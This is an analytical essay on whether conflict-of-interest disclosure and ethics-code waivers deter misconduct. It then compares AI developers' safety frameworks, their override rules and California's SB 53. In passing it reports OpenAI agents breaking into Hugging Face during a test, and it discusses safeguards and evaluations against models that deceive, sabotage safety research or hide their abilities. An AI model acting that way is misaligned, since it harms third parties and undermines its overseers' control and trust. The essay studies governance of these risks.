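A second experiment in Cain's dissertation largely avoided this problem. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh and were better at the task than those in the first experiment. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested about $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right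 direction, yet Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on earnings to those in the first experiment. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined strategic exaggeration and moral licensing more closely in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and still concluded that disclosure can backfire.

### What a sanction adds

The estimators could respond to a disclosure only by changing their guess, not by refusing to play or punishing an adviser who misled them. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave the person receiving advice both options.

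In the experiment, 202 students played once in anonymous pairs of one investor and one adviser. The investor had 100 points, worth $10, and chose how many to put into a risky asset. The investor also predicted a hidden number. If the prediction was within 10 of it, the invested points doubled, and otherwise they halved. The adviser knew that the number was between 26 and 50, so 38 was honest advice. But the adviser was paid 100 points plus 40% of the investor's prediction, as long as the investor put something in.

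Church and Kuang told some investors how the adviser earned money. They also let some investors commit to a sanction before knowing the result. An investor who had committed and then lost on the asset gave up 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the advice was more than 10 away from the true number, 32.

| Average | No disclosure, no sanction | Sanction only | Disclosure only | Disclosure and sanction |
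|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the advice from 38 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Distance of the investor's prediction from 32 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| Investor's earnings, in points | 93 | 102 | 112 | 134 |

Disclosure did not make these advisers more biased, perhaps because investors who distrusted them could choose not to invest. When investors knew about the conflict but could not sanction the adviser, 22% invested nothing, compared with none of those who had neither disclosure nor a sanction. The sanction did not help on its own, since investors who didn't know about the conflict had little reason to suspect the adviser. Investors got the best advice and earned the most when they had both disclosure and the sanction.

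Only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict used the sanction. At that rate an adviser's expected fine was less than 4 points, which he could recover by getting the investor to predict a number 10 higher. The advisers either overestimated the risk of a fine or cared about something besides the money.

The result is less firm than it looks. The group with both disclosure and a sanction differed significantly from the other three combined, but measuring what the sanction adds requires comparing only the two groups with disclosure. Their advice was off by 15 points without the sanction and 10 with it. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, that gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

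Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Conflicts in companies are often less clear-cut, as with the founder who means well when she lends her company money. Church and Kuang concede that the investors in their study could be certain of punishing bad advice, whereas a real investor would have to prove that the advice was biased and not merely unlucky.

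Competition may also discipline advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Shareholders can't choose among rival finance chiefs at one company, though they can buy shares in a different company.

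### Does a code work without a promise?

Davidson and Stevens (2013), in *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?*, tested the effect of the code itself. Their 124 students played nine rounds of a trust game, almost always with a new partner. Each round, the investor received between $5 and $13 and could send any part of it to the manager. The amount sent tripled, and the manager decided how much to return. A purely selfish manager returns nothing, so an investor who expects selfishness sends nothing.

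One group played without a code. In another, the manager began each round by reading a short code, modeled on section 406, that called for honesty, fairness and the ethical handling of conflicts. In the third group, the manager also had to accept or decline a statement that he would follow the code, and the investor saw his choice before sending any money.

| | No code | Code only | Code with certification |
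|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by managers, as a share of the amount sent | 63.5% | 59.5% | 89.3% |
| In rounds 1 to 4 | 64.5% | 74.7% | 100.3% |
| In rounds 6 to 9 | 60.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% |
| Sent by investors, as a share of their money | 36.9% | 31.7% | 49.6% |
| In rounds 1 to 4 | 38.3% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| In rounds 6 to 9 | 35.9% | 24.6% | 54.3% |

The code alone did no good on average, and conduct in that group got worse over time. Davidson and Stevens think the code raised investors' expectations and managers then disappointed them. In a questionnaire afterwards, only the managers who had to choose whether to certify tended to agree that returning nothing would have been unethical.

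Managers declined to certify only six times. They returned nothing in five of those cases and ten cents in the other, so a refusal was an accurate warning. A waiver notice could also warn shareholders, who learn from it that the company has released an officer from one of its rules. But they read it after they have bought their shares and the board has made its decision, whereas the investor in the game learned of the refusal before risking any money.

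Section 406 does not require officers to sign their company's code. Davidson and Stevens cite a survey in which top managers had signed 31% of codes, and their results suggest that a signature could matter more than publishing the code. The evidence is weaker than their statistics imply, because they treat several hundred decisions as independent when only about 20 managers made the decisions in each group. Even the managers in the certification group returned less, on average, than investors had sent them.

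### Did companies with codes behave better?

Belmont University announced a study by Ahluwalia, Ferrell and colleagues (2018), *Sarbanes–Oxley Section 406 Code of Ethics for Senior Financial Officers*, as support for section 406. They measured companies' conduct by their restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. According to the University of New Mexico's *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* (2016), 67 of 176 Fortune 500 companies had a specific code for their financial officers in 2005, and 77 had one a decade later, though the article's abstract dates the second check to 2011. Companies with a specific code caught misreporting earlier, and their restatements fell significantly.

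All 176 companies were subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so comparing them removes any effect the Act had on all large companies, for example through the new oversight of auditors. It doesn't remove the differences between companies that chose to write a special code and companies that relied on a general one or had none. Managers who wrote a special code may also have spent more on internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. The Act made large companies assess these controls and have auditors examine the assessment, starting around when the study begins. The extra spending could have reduced restatements even if nobody had read the codes.

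Comparing the same companies before and after they adopted a code would be better, but the number with a code rose by only ten. Restatements are also an ambiguous measure. A company may have few because its accounts are accurate or because nobody has found the errors.

The follow-up study, *Does being ethical pay?* (Ahluwalia, Ferrell and colleagues, 2024), has the same weakness. It looked at company value, profits and shareholder disputes. In their summary, *Does Being Ethical Pay for Firms?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), the researchers say they compared companies of similar size in the same industry. In the three years after 2005, companies with a special code had a market value nearly 10% higher relative to their assets, and profits 25% higher. These differences are too large to credit to a code alone and more likely reflect the kind of company that writes one.

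The post's figure for how much less companies with a code paid in audit fees, up to 16.3 cents per dollar of assets, can't be right as printed. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that would be $1.63 billion, many times what any company pays its auditors. Companies with a code had more shareholder disputes at first, which Ahluwalia and colleagues attribute to possible data limitations, and 57% fewer in the five years after 2011.

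*Characteristics and financial performance of no-ethics-code firms* (Persons) compares 94 companies that had no code for their top officers with 94 matched companies that had one. The companies without a code performed worse financially. This agrees with Ahluwalia and colleagues' results, but it also suggests that success may lead companies to adopt codes.

These studies examine whether a company has a code, and none measures whether the duty to disclose waivers deters anyone. A better test would count the deals with insiders that companies list in their proxy statements, before and after the rule. It would compare companies whose codes banned such deals before 2002 with companies whose codes allowed them with approval. If the duty to disclose deters such deals, they should have fallen mostly at the companies with bans. Rodrigues and Stegemoller's cross-check covers only the years after the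 Act, so it can't show whether deals fell.

### Can anyone act on a waiver notice?

The experiments suggest that disclosure helps when readers can act on it and the discloser expects them to. In the coin experiment, readers had no good response, and disclosure hurt them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, readers could stay out or impose a fine, and they did best when they had both options. Three experiments with different tasks can't prove that this explains the results, but it fits the theory of deterrence, in which publicity matters because of how readers may respond.

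In the laboratory, students played anonymously for about $20, while directors decide as a group, with lawyers, about much larger sums. Disclosure should be more effective in companies in one respect, because a notice names an officer who has a reputation to lose. But it should be less effective where companies can omit it, as many apparently did, whereas the researchers controlled every disclosure. The advisers in the experiments also could not give up the conflict of interest, so the results don't show whether a duty to disclose would stop an officer from seeking a waiver, which is the effect the NYSE hoped for.

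Shareholders are in a weak position to act. Suppose a company with 50 million shares overpays the finance chief's sister by $200,000 a year. An investor with 10,000 shares loses $40, too little to justify writing to the board. He could sell, but the market generally did not react to the waivers that companies filed. He could sue, but a federal appeals court has held that violations of an ethics code are not enough to support a securities claim, according to *Ninth Circuit*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability. The directors could cancel the contract or dismiss the officer, but if there was an express waiver, they approved it.

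That leaves large shareholders and the SEC. They would not need to act often, since only four of the 26 investors who had both disclosure and a sanction in Church and Kuang's experiment used the sanction. But the SEC apparently did not enforce the waiver rule in its early years, so boards had little reason to fear even an occasional case.

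## What do AI developers' safety frameworks say about overriding them?

OpenAI's chief executive can approve the release of a model even if the company's safety advisers think the safeguards are too weak. OpenAI promises to tell the public about a relaxed requirement only when it lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were not ready. No developer appears to have announced an override as such, though Anthropic has admitted small breaches of its own procedures.

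### Five developers, four questions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still at version 2, dated April 15, 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, an updated and renamed version of the company's first framework, on April 8. xAI's latest framework (2026) is dated June 30.

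In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework is therefore the place to look for rules about overrides.

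The table gives each developer's answers to four questions. "No rule found" does not prove that a framework is silent.

| Developer and version | Who may decide to go ahead | Who inside must know | What the public must learn | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | The chief executive or someone he designates | Normally the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee gets "visibility" | Test results and reasons for major releases; an acknowledgement if OpenAI lowers safeguards after a competitor's release; no deadline for either | The chief executive decides, normally after the advisory group's recommendation; review at least once a year |
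| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; no later rule found | Under version 2.2, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; no later rule found | Risk Reports, which Anthropic may redact | Under version 2.2, the board approves changes; Anthropic keeps a dated change log |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | The company's own governance bodies | No rule found | No rule found; in 2025 the company aimed to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks | No procedure found; the company lists dated versions |
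| Meta, April 2026 | No rule found | No rule found | No rule found, though Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model | No procedure found |
| xAI, June 2026 | No rule found | No rule found | No rule found | No procedure found; in December 2025 xAI planned to "continuously review and adjust" the text |

California law imposes its own duties on developers, whatever they write in their frameworks. Legislators increasingly refer to the frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), so a company that edits its framework may also be changing its legal duties.

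### How OpenAI decides to go ahead

OpenAI tests each covered model before release and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.

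The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes all final decisions. He may accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. He can decide without the group, and OpenAI says the advisers cannot "filibuster."

Suppose the group finds that a new model's safeguards are too weak and recommends a two-month delay, but the chief executive releases the model anyway. He can say he considers the safeguards sufficient, or that he accepts the remaining risk. Either way, he has used a power the framework gives him. This resembles a code of ethics with an approval clause. Under the securities lawyers' reading of "waiver," the chief executive has followed the rules and has nothing to report.

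An audit committee consists of directors who have no stake in the finance chief's deal. OpenAI's chief executive is less independent, because he is responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position as well as its safety. Directors also have less say at OpenAI than under the NYSE's waiver rules. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it, but the framework does not require the committee's approval beforehand. It also does not require the chief executive to tell the committee when he has rejected his advisers' recommendation.

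OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore notice that a release went against the group's advice. In November 2026, OpenAI still said that the advisory group and a board committee review such decisions.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluation of each kind of risk it tracks and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarize them. It sets no deadline for publishing and does not promise to say whether its advisers objected. A model that only OpenAI's staff use might not count as a major deployment.

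The chief executive, who can accept exceptions to the framework, also makes the final decision on changes to it. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which follows the same route as a recommendation about a model. Version 2 at least came with a list of 12 changes, which included removing persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks and giving safety drills a lower priority. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led with the removal of persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, presented it as more sharply focused, with stronger requirements.

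### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 version also contains the closest thing in any of these frameworks to a disclosed waiver. Another developer might release a model with High capability, or with the still more dangerous "Critical" capability, without safeguards like OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk, on three conditions:

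- OpenAI judges that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once an attacker can use a rival's unprotected model. For example, OpenAI might require identity checks before customers can use a model's strongest hacking abilities. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone, determined criminals would use that model instead. OpenAI could then drop the identity checks if it kept some protection that the rival lacked, such as monitoring for misuse, and told the public about the change.

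The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could go down to 4. If another rival later releases one at 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. It might judge each time that it had added little to the overall risk, and still end up with safeguards it would not have chosen in one step.

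In ethics-code terms, this is an approval under the code, because the framework itself allows it. OpenAI has nonetheless promised to disclose it, which is close to what Mori wants companies to do when they approve an officer's conflict of interest. The promise is vaguer than the SEC's rule on waivers. OpenAI has not set a deadline or said whether the acknowledgement would name the model, the safeguard or the person who decided. But OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were still better than its competitor's, whereas a company need not prove anything in a waiver notice.

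The clause appears to still be in the framework as of December 2026, since no later version has come to light. The next version may not include it. OpenAI announced in August that it would change the framework, and the announcement did not mention the clause. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever used it.

### Did OpenAI override its own rule for Astra?

OpenAI has a stricter rule for models that reach the Critical threshold, which it first had to apply in 2026. It must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI published the rule. The framework's appendix gives example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

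On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical status on September 1 and began to release the model that month, apparently without first updating the framework.

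OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It had paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had strengthened the isolated environments in which models run code and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying action, and staff who cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. Many Astra projects stayed on hold until they met the new requirements. If these controls amount to a Critical standard, OpenAI specified one before continuing, which the rule allows.

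An outsider can't check this, because OpenAI never put the standard into the framework. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, and the update was expected but not promised. Going ahead with Astra was therefore probably not a clear override. It is better described as an amendment that OpenAI announced in blog posts before it changed the text.

OpenAI still seems to be applying the old text. In November it gave the same Critical rating to a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, an article on the Russian-language news site The Insider. The article's description of the rating matches the April 2025 definition. It also reports that OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models a second time in late September, after further incidents with its agents, and resumed in October with stronger protections and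 no internet access for the models.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows a different gap. OpenAI's agents attacked the site during a test, and the company was not monitoring the model involved. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. On this account, nobody decided to go ahead without a required safeguard, so a duty to disclose overrides would have produced no notice.

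### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

When Anthropic introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, it said that it would pause the training of more powerful models if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. The policy graded models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and each higher level required stricter protection. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if either the model's capabilities were still far enough below the next threshold or the company had "implemented the ASL-3 Required Safeguards" and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

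If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it had to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures fell short, it had to restrict the model further, for example by withdrawing it from customers. It also had to stop training equally or more capable models until its security met the standard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. Its first section, "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety," turned much of what had been required of Anthropic into recommendations for all developers. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe." An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February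 2026) reported that, in practice, Anthropic will no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that needs stronger security, which will take the company another four months to put in place, and a rival's model is about equally good. Under version 2.2 of its policy, continuing to train more capable models would have been an override. Version 3.0 allows it, so Anthropic would have no override to disclose even though the risk is the same. Manne predicted that companies would loosen their ethics codes to avoid waivers, and the effect here is similar, although Anthropic changed its rule in public and gave its reasons.

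Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. It said that test results often left it unclear whether a model had reached a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped, and that a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. There had been earlier signs of the difficulty with thresholds. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely solely on its threshold assessments.

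Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are not firm commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, which version 3.0 calls for every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards in place. Outside experts review some of these reports.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, says the change is less abrupt than it looks. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast." These points are a fair defense of Anthropic's candor about the text, but they weaken the case for having relied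 on the pledge. If Anthropic could drop the commitment once competition made it a disadvantage, the commitment offered little protection when people most wanted it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organization GovAI prefers, on balance, honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. It values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

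Events since February have not shown whether the worry about imitation is justified. Google DeepMind published a new version within two months, and one analysis found it better overall. OpenAI added safeguards over the summer but has not yet published its new text. A stronger objection is that Anthropic could have been honest without removing the requirement altogether. It could have kept the pledge to pause and promised to publish a notice, with reasons, each time it decided not to honor it. The public would then have learned of each exception as it arose. Under a conditional rule, outsiders have to work out for themselves whether Anthropic currently believes it has a significant lead.

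Anthropic has relaxed a safeguard shortly before it would have applied to a model. On May 14, 2025, it changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against all sophisticated insiders, such as a highly skilled employee who tries to steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log, but someone reading the log on May 14 would not have known that the change would soon apply to a new model.

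Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 2, and three more versions had followed by July. Version 3.4 keeps the appendix on competitors, so the February approach still stands. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November is much narrower than the old pledge.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

The other three developers say less about who decides. Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework allowed a wide release only after an internal governance body had judged the safeguards adequate. Version 3.1 added a governance section. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls that section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

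Google DeepMind's commitment to disclosure is also weak. When it announced version 2.0 of its safety framework in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it would "aim to share information" with government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The public might not be told, and "aim" allows the company not to tell the government either. Disclosure would also depend on the danger rather than on any departure from the framework. In this respect it resembles Rodrigues and Stegemoller's proposal to require companies to report deals with insiders whatever their ethics codes say.

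Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four dated versions of its safety framework, the first from May 2024. According to the analysis of version 3.1, that version is the only one released without a press release, so a reader who relied on the company's announcements would have missed it.

Meta described its new framework in a blog post together with a safety report on Muse Spark, the first model it assessed under the new rules. Meta says that the framework defines threats, testing methods and thresholds for deployment, and that it tested Muse Spark before and after applying safeguards. These rules cover when to release a model, but not what happens if Meta wants to release one that falls short.

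In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said that the document complied with California's law and that the company planned to keep adjusting the document. It released a new version six months later. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade for safety and moved it from fourth to seventh place, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth and Anthropic kept the highest overall grade. The index covers six areas, and the framework is only part of what it grades, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a developer handles exceptions to its own rules.

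### Has any developer announced an override?

No developer appears to have announced that it went ahead without meeting a requirement of its framework. The closest case is from October 2024, when Anthropic first revised its policy. *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*, an article on a website about AI tools, mentions that the company admitted procedural gaps. For example, Anthropic said in its own announcement that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to some of its tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

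Anthropic reported these departures from its policy without a legal duty to do so. Like most of the ethics waivers that companies disclosed in 2007, they embarrassed nobody. Anthropic disclosed them together in a general announcement when it was replacing the rules it had broken, so a reader could not have learned of each one as it happened. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone had decided in advance to run the evaluations late, so the departures were breaches rather than overrides in the strict sense.

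OpenAI and Anthropic also let staff report breaches internally. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of its framework, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if they prove true. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer could go to the board, and the officer had to keep the board informed of substantial cases.

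Neither company promised in these provisions to publish the results, so a confirmed breach could end with a private reprimand. The SEC's rule also allows this, but it requires a company to report a breach it knowingly tolerates. OpenAI has made no comparable promise to report breaches it tolerates.

The lack of announced overrides does not show that there were none. Developers may have met every requirement, gone ahead under a power that their frameworks gave them, or kept an override private. Safety frameworks have no good equivalent of the proxy statements that Rodrigues and Stegemoller used as a cross-check. A researcher could compare the safeguards a framework requires with the reports that a developer publishes on each model, but the developer writes both and decides what to redact.

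## What must AI developers disclose by law when they depart from a framework?

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to tell the public when they change the text of their safety frameworks. None of these states requires a developer to announce that it has gone ahead without meeting one of its framework's requirements. Such an override is illegal in California and carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the developer has no duty to report it. Illinois comes closest to requiring a notice. From 2028, large developers there must hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditor's report must describe material departures from the framework and the reasons for them.

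### Who must follow California's law?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework.

The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but the revenue test can also exempt a company with a very capable model and few customers from the framework requirement. A laboratory with $300 million of revenue must publish a short report on each new model and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework.

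A framework under SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A company's rules on other matters may therefore fall outside the legal duty even if they appear in the same document.

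A developer's legal duties can also depend on which document counts as its framework. OpenAI has both the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. If it relies on the newer document to comply with SB 53, it could argue that violating the older one broke only a voluntary promise.

### What must a developer publish in California?

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's own use of them. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, summarized the law's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate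 honestly about it."

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A US public company that amends its code of ethics has only four business days to disclose the change, but the SEC does not require it to give reasons.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to fulfill its framework. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

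SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception may excuse a developer that misreads its own framework in good faith for saying that it complied, but it doesn't excuse the failure to comply.

### Must a developer announce an override?

No clause in SB 53 requires a developer to announce an override. Suppose a company's framework requires an outside laboratory to test, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The laboratory is busy until March, but the company wants to release its model on January 6.

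- Waiver: the executives decide to skip the test this once. The company has broken the law but does not have to announce the decision.
- Approval: the framework lets the chief executive dispense with the test if he considers the risk low, and he does. The company has complied.
- Amendment: on January 5 the company deletes the requirement. It has until February 4 to publish the new text and its justification, by which time customers will have used the model for four weeks.
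- Silence: the staff forget the test, and a manager who finds out in February does nothing. The company has broken the law and again has nothing to announce.

SB 53 does not specify whether an amendment to a framework takes effect before the company publishes it. A company could therefore claim to be following a version that no outsider had seen.

Outsiders might catch the waiver by reading the report on the model. The report must cover the involvement of outside evaluators, so a careful reader could compare it with the framework and notice that the laboratory's test was missing, much as Rodrigues and Stegemoller checked proxy statements against codes. This comparison is less useful for a safeguard that the public can't see, such as protection against theft by employees. It is impossible for a model that only the developer's staff use, because SB 53 requires a report only when a developer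 makes a model available to others.

### Who enforces SB 53?

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. A company can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement or fails to report a serious incident. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so one release without two required safeguards might be one violation or two.

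Even the maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies concerned, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. If releasing a model two months early earned that developer $50 million, it would still be $49 million better off after the fine, leaving aside any damage to its reputation.

Enforcement also depends on the attorney general learning of a violation. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to him. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Employees are probably the most likely source of information about an override that the company never recorded as a decision. The public won't learn much from their reports, which are exempt from California's public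 records law. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary, but only of anonymized and aggregated information.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 was about what a framework required. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report on its new coding model. The launch was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

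*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law. For models with High cybersecurity risk, the framework requires safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have these in place before the release. The system card describes many measures against criminals who might misuse the model, including monitoring and identity checks, but those address a different danger.

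OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Nolan, the company had used the system card to clarify the wording. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said that tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

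The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its claim, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote in it that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to carry out sabotage, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. But Apollo also found that the model rarely acted deceptively. Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage cyberattacks, and it solved none of the challenges. So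 the model could have improved at working alone while remaining far below the level that OpenAI had in mind.

OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It applied its cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but it did not apply the safeguards against misconduct because imperfect tests had not shown autonomy. The framework may allow this difference, but OpenAI wrote the wording it now calls ambiguous, and the difference is odd for a company that described its approach as precautionary.

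OpenAI's position resembles the American Bar Association committee's view that a company that interprets its code and finds no breach has not granted a waiver. If OpenAI only explained what its framework had always meant, it did not depart from the framework. If the explanation narrowed the rule, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI should have published a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework is still dated April 2025.

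When Nolan asked about the complaint in February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or public finding on GPT-5.3-Codex has been reported since.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in triggered no report

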